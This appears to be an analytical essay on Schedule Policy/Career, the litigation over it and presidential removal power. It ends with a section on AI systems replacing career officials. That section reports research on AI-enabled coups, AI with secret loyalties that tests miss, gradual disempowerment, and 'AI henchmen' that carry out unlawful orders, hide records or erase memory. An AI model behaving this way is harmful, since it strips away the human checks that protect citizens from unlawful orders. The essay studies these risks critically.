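The number of capable successors willing to carry out an order may well be lower when the order is unlawful. The person best able to run a grants office is likely to know the grants statutes, so she is also more likely to see why her predecessor refused. Competence does not make an official more likely to refuse a lawful order, and may even make her more willing to carry it out, because she can see how to do so properly. The shortage of capable, willing successors therefore gives some protection against illegal orders in particular,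 but only where the work is difficult.

An agency can replace an official far faster when it needs only a signature than when it needs the official's work. In the Adams case, the Justice Department found someone to sign within about an hour, but changing how a payment system works takes people who understand the system.

Selection is also unreliable, because applicants who want the job can praise an executive order they dislike, and sincere applicants may change their minds when they read the file. The Trump administration had promoted both Sassoon and Reuveni only weeks before they refused.

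Hiring also takes time. Before 2025, agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job, and Trump set a target of under 80. The new official then has to learn the work. OPM does not appear to have published how many Schedule Policy/Career posts are vacant or how long agencies take to fill them, so these posts cannot be compared with the average.

An agency can shorten the vacancy by naming an acting official, usually the deputy. The deputy already knows the job but has often worked with the dismissed official for years and may read the law the same way. The agency can also bring in someone from outside the office, divide the duties, or automate part of the work.

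Political appointees have not been a stable source of replacements. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump is staffing up agencies with political appointees*, cites another Partnership analysis showing that more than 930 Schedule C appointees and non-career senior executives left during the first 18 months of Trump's second term. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs*, reports that Senate-confirmed appointees were also leaving in record numbers while Trump made historically few nominations. People leave such jobs for many reasons, including better pay, so the departures do not measure disagreement. They suggest, however, that an administration that can attract supporters may still have trouble keeping them.

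These limits matter most when an administration wants to replace many officials at once. Filling 8,000 posts would take about 12 percent as many hires as the whole government made in 2025, which is possible in principle. But nearly all of these posts are senior, and the natural candidates are the deputies and division chiefs one grade below, whose own jobs would then need filling. A president who only wants a particular document signed has a much smaller problem, since he needs to find just one person, who has to serve only until it is signed.

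## What courts and Congress can still change

Trump revived the schedule in January 2025. No judge had ruled on whether it is lawful by mid-November 2026, and none appears to have done so by early December. The 8,000 converted officials therefore remain at-will employees unless a court, Congress or a later president changes their status.

### The lawsuits

Opponents filed four lawsuits within 17 days of the January 2025 order. All four cases then waited for OPM to finish its rule, and two also waited for Trump to name the affected jobs.

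| Lawsuit | Court and judge | Latest major step | Ruling on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump | Washington, Jia Cobb | Government asked for dismissal, October 7, 2026 | None |
| Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump | Maryland, Paula Xinis | Plaintiffs asked to file a new complaint, March 4, 2026 | None |
| American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump | Washington, Jia Cobb | Unions withdrew the case, November 24, 2025 | None |
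| Government Accountability Project v. Office of Personnel Management | Washington, Paul Friedman | Government filed its reply brief for dismissal, November 6, 2026 | None |

The case that the Government Accountability Project brought with an association of active and retired federal employees is the furthest along. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists statements from seven association members whose jobs Trump converted, and one from Erez Reuveni, the dismissed Justice Department lawyer. The government opposed the seven members' request to use pseudonyms. The treasury employees' case is a few weeks behind, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*.

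The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and another union dropped their suit to join the one in Maryland, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The joint complaint they proposed in March, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), predates the conversions and calls the order that would make them "forthcoming". As of October 19, the docket showed no decision from Judge Xinis on whether to accept it. By then AFGE, the largest federal employee union, had gone almost eleven months without its own complaint before a court on this issue.

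None of the dockets shows a request for a preliminary injunction, so the schedule stays in force while the cases run.

The government has focused on keeping the courts from deciding the main questions. In April 2025 it argued that the Maryland plaintiffs were challenging a policy that might never affect them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*. It also argued that an organization cannot sue merely because it has spent time and money responding to a policy. The June conversions have largely removed the first objection for groups with converted members, but the second is still a problem for groups without them.

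The government can also argue that Congress sent personnel disputes to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) rather than ordinary courts. Converted officials would then have to turn to a board that, in February 2026, repealed its own rule allowing appeals against such conversions.

### What the policy exclusion means

The plaintiffs could defeat the whole schedule by persuading a court that only political appointees' jobs can have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character." No job in Schedule Policy/Career would then qualify.

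The history of the exclusion mostly favors the plaintiffs, as the Government Accountability Project sets out in its complaint. The Senate committee behind the 1978 act called the exclusion "an extension of the exception for appointments confirmed by the Senate" and wrote that the positions were then Schedule C or noncareer executive posts. Before the 1990 amendments, a House committee explained that lawyers, teachers and scientists would gain appeal rights because they expected to keep their jobs, while presidential appointees and Schedule C employees had little reason to expect this. The MSPB wrote in 1986, and repeated in 1997, that the exclusion's wording was "a shorthand way of describing positions to be filled by 'political appointees'".

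Later statutes support the same conclusion. At least four define a "political appointee" to include someone whose position is outside the competitive service because of its policy character. Trump gave that reason for excepting the jobs on his list. Read literally, one of these definitions would make a converted career analyst at the Department of Homeland Security a political appointee, although the administration insists she is not one.

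OPM reads each of the four terms separately and concludes that together they describe "policy-influencing" jobs, not only political appointments. Its best argument is that the text describes positions, not how their occupants are chosen. In the same 1978 act, Congress used the term "noncareer appointee" for political members of the Senior Executive Service, so it had a clearer term available. OPM can also argue that the later statutes define a term only for their own purposes, and that presidents did not lose a power by leaving it unused for four decades.

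Judges will also have to determine how much of this question courts can decide. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. But Congress can leave a decision to the executive branch, and section 7511 excludes a position that "has been determined" to have the required character. The plaintiffs can accept that the president decides which jobs meet the standard and still argue that a court must decide what the standard means.

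A court could also hold that career jobs can qualify, but not merely because they influence policy. The statute refers to determining, making and advocating policy, and OPM added the word "influencing." On that reading, Trump could probably convert the job of a division head who decides what goes into a regulation. He would have more trouble with some jobs that the Government Accountability Project found in the appendix, such as those of a Navy cyber training planner and an economist whose post the Navy had advertised at GS-14 and below.

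The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger case on what the exclusion means, mainly because the later statutes are enacted law and not just committee reports. But the text is ambiguous enough that the government could win, especially before a Supreme Court that has repeatedly expanded the president's control over the executive branch.

### Whether the exception was necessary

In *NTEU v. Horner*, the federal appeals court in Washington treated the word "necessary" in section 3302 as a limit judges can enforce. The decision binds Judges Cobb and Friedman, but not Judge Xinis in Maryland.

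The government's best answer is that Congress gave this power to the president, who this time made the finding himself. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review that decision.

The plaintiffs can reply that "necessary" would mean nothing if the president's declaration were enough to satisfy it. Trump's stated reasons are also weak. He declared the exceptions necessary "because of" the jobs' policy character, and the only facts he cited were surveys in which managers doubted that they could dismiss people. Such exceptions mainly concern hiring, but agencies must still fill most of these jobs by competition, so any necessity concerned firing.

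This is a promising argument, but winning on it alone might not achieve much, because Trump could sign a new order with better reasons and make the officials at-will again.

### Job protection as property

The due process claim extends the *Loudermill* decision, which treated a protected job as property. The plaintiffs argue that the protection is also property, so the government must give officials notice and a hearing before removing it. OPM stated in its rule that it would not provide "individualized due process". At the time, it expected to convert 50,000 jobs and estimated that the people in about 45,000 of them would lose protection they had already earned.

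Two Denver tax cases show when courts require the government to hold individual hearings. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court required no individual hearings because the decision applied to everyone and did not depend on facts about any one owner.

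The government can compare the schedule to the second case, because Trump converted thousands of positions at once under general criteria. But whether a job has a policy character depends on what its holder does, and for some small agencies the list names a single general counsel or finance officer. The Government Accountability Project also alleges that position descriptions are often wrong and that agencies classified similar jobs differently. A hearing could correct such mistakes.

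The government has another good argument that the exclusion was part of the statute all along. On this reading, an official never had a right to keep her protection if the president determined that her job was a policy job, so he took away nothing she was entitled to. The plaintiffs have to show that this determination is more than a condition built into the right.

Even if employees win their constitutional challenge, the Constitution would guarantee them only a fair procedure. An agency could hear a grants official explain her duties, decide that they still involve policy, and convert her job. The guarantee would also help only people already in their jobs, because their successors would not have earned any protection.

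### How a court can review the president's orders

The plaintiffs challenge OPM's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA does not treat the president as an agency, so they challenge Trump's orders with an older kind of claim, that he acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers. Such claims occasionally succeed. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order by President Bill Clinton on companies that replace striking workers, because it conflicted with labor law.

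In the Maryland case, the government called a challenge to the orders "an extraordinary vehicle" that requires "an unambiguous lack of authority". If the courts agree, the plaintiffs need only have the better reading of the exclusion to win against the rule, but to win against the orders they must show that the government's reading of the same words is plainly wrong.

Challengers could defeat OPM's rule in court but still lose against Trump's orders. When a court sets a rule aside, the previous one normally returns. That would revive the 2024 rule's guarantee that employees moved against their will keep their job protection, a guarantee that Trump's January 2025 order did not suspend. The people now in the converted jobs would probably regain their protection, while anyone hired after them would be at-will. OPM would contest this, because it describes Trump's orders as "self-executing" and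 its own rule as merely updating the regulations to match.

The plaintiffs also challenge OPM's reasoning. For example, the Government Accountability Project objects that OPM relied heavily on James Sherk's report about officials who resisted Trump, without disclosing that Sherk now works in the White House and helped design the schedule. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but an agency that changes its policy usually needs only to give good reasons and respond to serious objections, and OPM wrote long responses. If OPM lost on this ground, it could issue a better-supported rule.

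### The president's removal power, from *Myers* to *Slaughter*

A constitutional argument underlies the statutory ones. Article II gives the executive power to the president alone and makes him responsible for faithfully executing the laws, which he cannot do without subordinates. The administration reasons that he can answer for their work only if he controls them, and that he controls them only if he can remove them.

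In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required, and the court held that requirement unconstitutional. But it left in place *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which let Congress restrict the removal of lower-ranking officers appointed by department heads. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the court also let Congress restrict the removal of members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

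The court then narrowed these exceptions in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), holding 5–4 that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts described two remaining exceptions, one for expert commissions like the FTC of 1935 and one for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

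*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, eliminated the first exception. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without a cause the statute recognized. The court upheld her removal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

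Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* describes the holding as concerning the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The holding does not settle whether Congress may protect the career staff below them. Most career staff are probably not "officers" in the constitutional sense, which the court limits to people in continuing positions with significant legal authority. The court also enlarged the removal power in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), but it took care not to cast doubt on the civil service system.

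The administration can still use the reasoning in *Slaughter*. If the president must control a commissioner because she exercises executive power, that may also be a reason for him to control a grants officer, who exercises it too. Roberts accepted that not every office carries executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and neither example helps an official in an ordinary department. The administration can also argue from the second exception in *Seila Law* that Congress may not protect an officer who makes policy.

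Defenders of the civil service reasonably reply that a president can keep control without being able to dismiss everyone at will. If he can dismiss an agency head, he can have that head give a grants officer a lawful instruction, and the agency can remove the officer for cause if she defies it. The Constitution also lets Congress create offices and pass the laws needed to run them, so the president's legal position is weak when he acts against Congress's wishes.

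OPM argues that a ban on the schedule "would raise serious constitutional concerns" for both officers and ordinary employees. The argument could help the government even if no court fully accepts it, because judges often prefer a reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional question.

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not given Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, a chance to argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling supports the idea that for-cause protection includes a right to be heard. But Cook still had that protection when Trump dismissed her, while an official converted to Schedule Policy/Career must first show that she never lawfully lost hers.

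### What Congress could do

Congress could settle the statutory dispute by changing the law. The best-known proposal is the Saving the Civil Service Act. Representatives Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, reintroduced it in January 2025, a few days before Trump's order. It would confine exceptions from the competitive service to the five schedules that existed in September 2020. It would also require an employee's written consent to certain moves and limit how many people an agency could transfer in one presidential term.

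The sponsors wrote the bill before Trump had reclassified any officials. A version passed now would need to specify whether it returned the 8,000 jobs to their old status and whether officials dismissed in the meantime could reclaim their posts.

Congress could more simply write into section 7511 that the exclusion covers only noncareer appointees who are expected to leave with the president, much as OPM's 2024 rule did. No later president could then remove the definition by executive order or through OPM. Congress would have to make the same change in section 2302 to restore protection against retaliation. But if the Supreme Court extended *Slaughter* to career officials who make policy, a statute could not constitutionally protect them.

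Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on the schedule. It can put such a limit in a spending bill that the president needs, which makes the limit harder to veto. Congress used a spending law to cancel the shutdown layoffs in 2025. But these limits usually expire with the funding, and they work better against expensive programs than against dismissals, since a termination letter costs almost nothing. Congress would have to forbid agencies both to convert more jobs and to dismiss anyone under the schedule.

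None of these measures is likely to become law while Trump is president. In 2022, the House passed an earlier version of Connolly's bill by 225 votes to 204, but the Senate never voted on it. Connolly died in May 2025. Neither chamber appears to have passed the current bill, which expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its supporters will then have to introduce it again.

A related measure won a majority in the House, but not the two-thirds that each chamber needs to override a veto. In December 2025, the House voted 231 to 195, or 54 percent, to restore union rights that Trump had removed by executive order, after a majority of members signed a petition to force the vote. Unions were still fighting the order in court in the autumn of 2026, according to AFGE (2026). A spending limit has the best chance under Trump, because he might accept one to avoid a shutdown. A permanent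 definition probably has to wait for a president who would sign it.

### What a later president could reverse

On his first day, a new president could revoke the orders that established the schedule and return the listed jobs to the services they came from. Chapters 23 and 75 would again cover officials who had served long enough, because only his predecessor's determination had excluded their jobs.

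Judging by the last two rewrites, OPM would need more than six months to change its regulations. Until then, the regulations would not block a new conversion, but this would matter little while the president opposed one.

Restoring the old rules would not reinstate officials whom agencies had already dismissed. Suppose the grants official loses her job in October 2026 and a new president revokes the schedule in January 2029. The order would change the status of her former job, but by then someone else might hold it, or the agency might have abolished it. She would receive back pay only if a court, MSPB or another competent authority found her dismissal unlawful, or the government agreed to settle a claim.

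A new administration could offer to rehire career officials who were removed. Former career employees can often return to competitive-service jobs without competing again, but the agency needs a vacancy and they have to want to return. By then they may have retired, moved or found better-paid work.

A victory in court would help her more than a new president's order, because she could argue that she had been a protected employee all along. She would still have to bring her own case. MSPB normally allows 30 days to appeal a removal, so she would need the board to excuse her delay. Even a successful challenge may achieve little for people who have been out of their jobs for months, as Judge Alsup's ruling on the probationary dismissals shows.

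Her successor might gain more from the reversal than she would. If he had been hired through a competition and served long enough, he would become a protected official when the job left the schedule, even if the previous administration had chosen him because he was willing to sign. A new president would therefore have a reason to use the at-will power before giving it up, or to keep it, as Poland's new government did with its senior officials after 2023.

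## What changes when AI takes over the official's task

An agency that dismisses a career official for blocking an order still needs someone to do her job, and her successor may refuse too. The agency can avoid that risk by giving the task to an AI system, so that no person is needed at that step. In the grants official's case, the system could review the disputed grants and draft the cancellation, and a political appointee could sign it.

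### Dismissal and AI substitution compared

Suppose an AI system does the grants official's work as well as she did and follows whatever instructions the agency gives it.

| | Dismissing the official | Giving her task to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Willing successor | The agency must find someone both able and willing | The agency needs an able system and writes its instructions |
| Training | Months for each new person | Possibly long for the first system, very short for each copy |
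| Execution | Varies from one official to another | Nearly the same everywhere |
| Witnesses | The dismissed official and her successor | The few people who write the instructions or read the records |
| Personal legal risk | Falls on whoever carries out the order | Falls only on the people who direct the system |
| Change of course under a new leader | Requires persuading or replacing many people | Requires new instructions |

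The first difference matters most for unlawful orders, because capable people willing to carry them out are scarce. An AI system can give the agency an official's knowledge without the official's reluctance to carry out such orders. Using AI also saves time, since an agency with one working system can run as many copies as it can pay for.

A hundred officials who receive the same doubtful order will carry it out at different speeds, and some will ask questions first. This limits the damage and gives courts time to act. But this variation among officials also means that two people with identical claims can get different answers, and an AI system might treat them more fairly.

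*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda from people connected with the Institute for Law & AI, begins with the reasons why subordinates sometimes resist a president. Their incentives differ from the president's, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them, and they have their own moral and political commitments. Conversion to Schedule Policy/Career weakens the legal protection but leaves the other reasons in place. An AI system that replaced an official would have none of these reasons by default, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect developers to optimize it for obedience unless the law requires something else.

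Leaks would also become rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Developers will build government AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may come to prefer these systems for their most controversial work. Firing an official, by contrast, often makes disclosure more likely. Reuveni, the Justice Department lawyer, sent Congress his account after the department fired him. If an agency automated the task years earlier, there is no dismissed official to give such an account.

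People also refuse because of personal legal risk, which Lebryk raised at the Treasury. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no one can meaningfully punish an AI system. In the refusal model, the system loses nothing by complying or by being dismissed, so its behavior depends entirely on its design. The people who direct it can still be liable, but there are fewer of them, and immunity doctrines often protect government officials from lawsuits.

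The agenda adds two problems that have no close parallel in the dismissal of officials. An AI system might finish an unlawful action before a judge can forbid it, leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. It might also act online without revealing that it works for the government, so victims would not know whom to sue.

### Four approvals with fewer people

In the earlier illustration, four officials each refused an unlawful order with probability r, so the order passed with probability (1 - r)⁴. If AI systems that never refuse take over three of the posts, only one person can still stop the order, and it passes with probability 1 - r. At r = 0.3, the order's chance of passing rises from 24 percent to 70 percent.

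| Posts held by AI systems | Order passes, r = 0.3 | Order passes, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 66% |
| 1 | 34% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Automating three posts therefore raises the order's chance of getting through about as much as frightening all four officials until r falls to 0.1. An administration that did both would get its order through nine times out of ten.

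The result depends on whether the officials judge independently. If all four always made the same decision, the order would pass 70 percent of the time with or without the AI systems. Automation removes the most protection where officials check different things, such as when a lawyer reads the statute and a payments official checks whether Congress appropriated the money.

Automation also lets more lawful orders through. If each official wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful orders, 19 percent fail with four officials and 5 percent with one. Out of 100 orders, five of them unlawful, automating three of the four posts lets through about 13 more lawful orders and about two more unlawful ones. Fear of dismissal produced almost the same trade-off, so on these invented numbers, anyone who thinks the trade-off is worthwhile for at-will employment should think the same for automation.

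### Staff as ballast

Three weeks into Trump's second term, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, raised the prospect of AI replacing public servants. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that an executive order often has no real effect until it changes what public servants do. Public servants are so numerous, and stay so long, that they act as "ballast" against abrupt change. A president who wants a different government has to persuade or replace them, which is a huge undertaking. If AI systems did their work, the president could replace one system with another or rewrite its rules. Schneier and Sanders therefore thought that Trump's purge might be the last one a president would need.

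Their examples involve discretion more than outright illegality. An agency could redirect a welfare program to favor one group over another by changing one prompt, the written instructions for a language model. The same kind of change could lead an immigration agency to detain different people, or a regulator to start or stop scrutinizing a company. The statutes would stay the same. Written law always leaves room for judgment, and many people now share in that judgment, including career officials who usually outlast the president. Automation would move much of that judgment to whoever controls the instructions.

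The person who decides how the AI behaves might not work for the government. Schneier and Sanders warn that a few companies decide how the leading models behave, can change a model's biases without anyone outside noticing, and have reasons to please political leaders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the related danger that a company could direct its AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit its business. An administration that automated a task to avoid the discretion of career officials might hand part of that discretion to a supplier.

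Schneier and Sanders accept that elected leaders could use AI to carry out voters' wishes quickly, and they would welcome AI that public institutions develop openly. Their main point is that elections would matter more, because a new president could change far more in his first week. The argument is weaker if agencies buy many separate systems, since someone would have to change each one. It also applies to good changes as much as bad ones, because career officials also slow down a president who is correcting an abuse.

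### Rozenshtein on presidential control

Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor and one of the agenda's three authors, connects AI to the constitutional dispute over dismissal. The administration holds the unitary executive theory, which says that the president must control all executive power. Bernstein and Rodríguez explain in *The Diffuse Executive* (2023) that a president cannot direct every action personally, so the theory relies on dismissal as a substitute for control.

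Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the power to remove officials has been a poor substitute for directing their work. He quotes President Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. A president cannot follow what almost three million federal employees are doing, and many of them do not know what he wants. On this view, even a complete victory in cases such as *Trump v. Slaughter* would give a president less control than either side expects, because the main obstacle to control has always been practical.

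Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove that obstacle in four steps.

1. The White House uses AI to read employees' emails, memos and messages. Rozenshtein cites DOGE's use of a language model to sort replies to its mass emails, although he later said that he did not know how far this had gone.
2. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, so that it predicts his views. Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT".
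3. Agencies check their memos and decisions against the model. The president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential position on organic food labels or a wetlands permit.
4. White House staff regularly show the president a sample of the results and correct the model where he disagrees.

Under this arrangement, the grants official could keep her job and her protection against dismissal, but she would have to clear her decisions with the model.

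Control of this kind would strengthen the president's other powers. Rozenshtein expects AI to expand those powers too, through more frequent emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass persuasion and secret military systems. He does not oppose AI in government, which he thinks could bring faster service and less bias. But he asks whether the friction that unitary theorists regard as a defect helps protect the country from tyranny.

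In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith, also a law professor, doubted that anyone could train a model on preferences as unstable as Trump's. He gave the example of a military strike on a boat near Venezuela, after which Trump said he would not have wanted the second attack. Rozenshtein replied that AI would help least with such prominent decisions, where close advisers already try to work out what the president wants, and most in remote offices where no one does. He added that a president would compare the model with his human subordinates, who also misread him.

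Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, since presidents learn new facts from their agencies. He suggested that a sensible president might prefer models trained on a trusted defense secretary or on lower-ranking experts. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought this would still increase the president's control. He said that whether the executive branch needs human deliberation at all is an empirical question.

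That answer is too hasty for gatekeepers, because their refusals sometimes give a president information he would have acted on had he known it. A grants officer can use a model of the president's past statements to predict what he would probably say about a cancellation if he knew what she knows. But he can't learn from the model that a statute he has never read forbids the cancellation, unless someone has built it to check.

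Goldsmith's last doubt was whether the federal government is competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded it probably could not build the complete version. He thought agencies could sooner automate particular kinds of decisions, such as those on asylum applications, and let each administration make approval easier or harder. He added that lawyers would consider even a 10 percent increase in a president's power a very big change. The concession makes his argument less dramatic but more convincing, because it no longer requires a single system that reaches every office.

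Jason DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues instead in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater change would come from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office, which would advise the president directly. The model might consist of separate agents for defense, finance and other subjects, each connected to the government's data. DiNapoli expects presidents to adopt something like this because company executives and presidents' own subordinates already use AI.

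If DiNapoli is right, officials lose another source of influence. A president listens to a career expert partly because she knows things he cannot easily find out elsewhere. Once a model can supply the same facts, he can ignore her objection without firing her or automating her job. DiNapoli warns, however, that a model that flatters the president could create an echo chamber.

### Coups and gradual disempowerment

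*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, applies the argument about cooperation to illegal seizures of power. Anyone who seizes power illegally has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. The report describes three ways advanced AI could change this. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that tests do not detect. A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

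A coup is far more serious than the cancellation of a few grants, and the report concerns AI much more capable than an office assistant. Coups also usually depend on the armed forces, so a career official's signature is rarely the last obstacle. Civilian officials matter earlier, when a government decides which systems to buy, who controls them and whether anyone tests them for hidden loyalties. A president who wants obedient software should also worry about hidden loyalties, because the software might obey someone else.

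The next danger can arise without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Governments need votes where there are elections, but they also depend, less visibly, on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Even a dictatorship needs people in its security forces, and those people can question orders.

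Kulveit and his co-authors compare a highly automated state to countries that live on oil revenue. A government that does not need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. AI could have the same effect if it produced most of the taxable income. Automated policing could also make protest less effective, and automated administration could leave fewer officials able to refuse orders. Governments would still have good reasons to adopt AI, which could lower costs and give them an advantage over rival states. It could also give rulers more control, because AI systems that work as intended do not build power bases of their own or challenge authority out of conviction.

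The state could seem to work well for a long time after AI takes over officials' tasks. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, in which people still vote but have less and less influence over what happens. In their worst case, the state stops serving human interests at all.

The comparison with oil is suggestive, but it does not show the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may survive when a government needs its people less, which is a reason to settle the rules while it still depends on them. A gatekeeper's refusal is a small part of that dependence and, by itself, weak evidence about whether a whole state would stop serving its citizens.

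People who worry about concentrated power may still support the use of AI in government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls very advanced AI among the main dangers of the coming years. It also recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to the government's use of advanced AI, because officials without it might be unable to keep up with events. The two positions are compatible, but those obstacles may include some of the people who could refuse an unlawful use of AI.

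### The case for faithful execution

Supporters of presidential control can reply that voters are entitled to an obedient executive branch. Goldsmith put it to Rozenshtein that the president is elected and the bureaucracy is not, so if the law constrains the AI, it is hard to see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship.

This repeats the argument from elections, which is in one respect stronger for AI than for dismissal. An AI system complies without the threat of dismissal, so the government avoids the harm caused by frightening its staff. It also would not have the morale problem that Spenkuch and his colleagues suspected among procurement officers.

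Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose. He also said that a balance between the president, Congress and the career bureaucracy may reflect what the public wants better than the president does alone. He acknowledged that the disagreement is then about democratic theory, which AI does not settle.

A narrower answer, which requires no theory of democracy, is that the Constitution requires the president to execute the laws faithfully, and Congress wrote those laws. A model trained on the president's preferences measures whether a decision agrees with him, not whether it agrees with the statute. Goldsmith's objection holds as long as something makes the system follow the statute when it conflicts with the president's preferences.

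### AI systems that refuse unlawful instructions

Developers could build AI systems to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan distinguish "AI henchmen", which serve their users even when this means breaking the law, from "law-following" AI, which serves its users loyally but refuses to break the law for them. They give the example of an order to assassinate a political rival, which the AI must refuse. They propose that Congress fund government AI agents only after the government shows that the agents follow the law.

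The fuller academic version, *Law-Following AI* (2025), proposes that the law give AI agents duties without giving them rights. We blame the murderer for a stabbing rather than the knife, but if a knife could detect the murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require knives to do so. The article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, already tell their models to avoid illegal acts. That weakens the assumption that government systems will be obedient by default. The article still predicts demand for AI henchmen, because every legal limit makes a system less useful to someone who wants to break the law.

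The four-approval model shows roughly how often such a system would have to refuse unlawful orders. Suppose copies of one AI hold three of the posts and always reach the same answer, while a person who refuses 30 percent of unlawful orders holds the fourth. If the AI also refuses 30 percent, an unlawful order passes 49 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when four such people decide independently. The AI has to refuse about two-thirds of unlawful orders to be as good a check as the three officials it replaced. If it refuses 90 percent, only 7 percent of unlawful orders pass.

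A well-built system could therefore protect the law better than officials who fear being fired, or even officials who are secure in their jobs. The harder problem is who decides what is lawful. Many disputed orders come with a government lawyer's opinion that they are legal, and an agency could instruct its system to accept such opinions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves ask whether a law-following requirement would interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. LawAI, the institute behind much of this work, describes a similar disagreement in the debate around Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. That disagreement is about what contracts permitting "any lawful use" of a model allow, and who decides.

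If an AI system blocks an agency head's order but the agency head can rewrite its instructions or switch to another supplier, the block is about as secure as an at-will official's refusal, and a replacement can be in use the same afternoon.

### Records instead of witnesses

An AI system can keep a complete record of its instructions and output. Human officials often leave a much less complete record, especially if their superiors tell them to phone instead of emailing, as Reuveni says his did. A superior who wants an AI system to act has to give it an instruction, and a full log would preserve that instruction.

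No one can look inside an official's head, so the criticism that AI is a black box applies to officials too. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that courts have found ways to review human decisions despite the problem. Investigators could also rerun an AI system with one fact changed, such as an applicant's political party, which they cannot do with a person.

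These advantages depend on the agency keeping the records and letting someone else see them. *Law-Following AI* warns that an agent's memory may be erasable, which would leave investigators with less evidence than a human accomplice would. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine an AI system at the tax agency that selects the president's opponents for audits without leaving any sign of a deliberate choice. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act may cover some inputs and outputs of a model that advises the president, and that Congress could make funding depend on preserving them.

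Even good records do not fully replace a witness. Reuveni knew which few messages mattered, and he took them to Congress without being asked. If the record is a log with millions of entries, held by the agency that gave the unlawful instruction, an outsider needs some reason to suspect a problem and the power to demand the log.

### Decisions the law gives to a human officer

Some legal powers belong to a particular official, and an agency cannot simply transfer them to software. But many duties are easier to reassign. The Congressional Research Service explains that another government employee can probably perform a duty unless a statute or regulation expressly requires a particular officer to do it. This rule does not clearly cover an AI system, because an AI system is not an employee.

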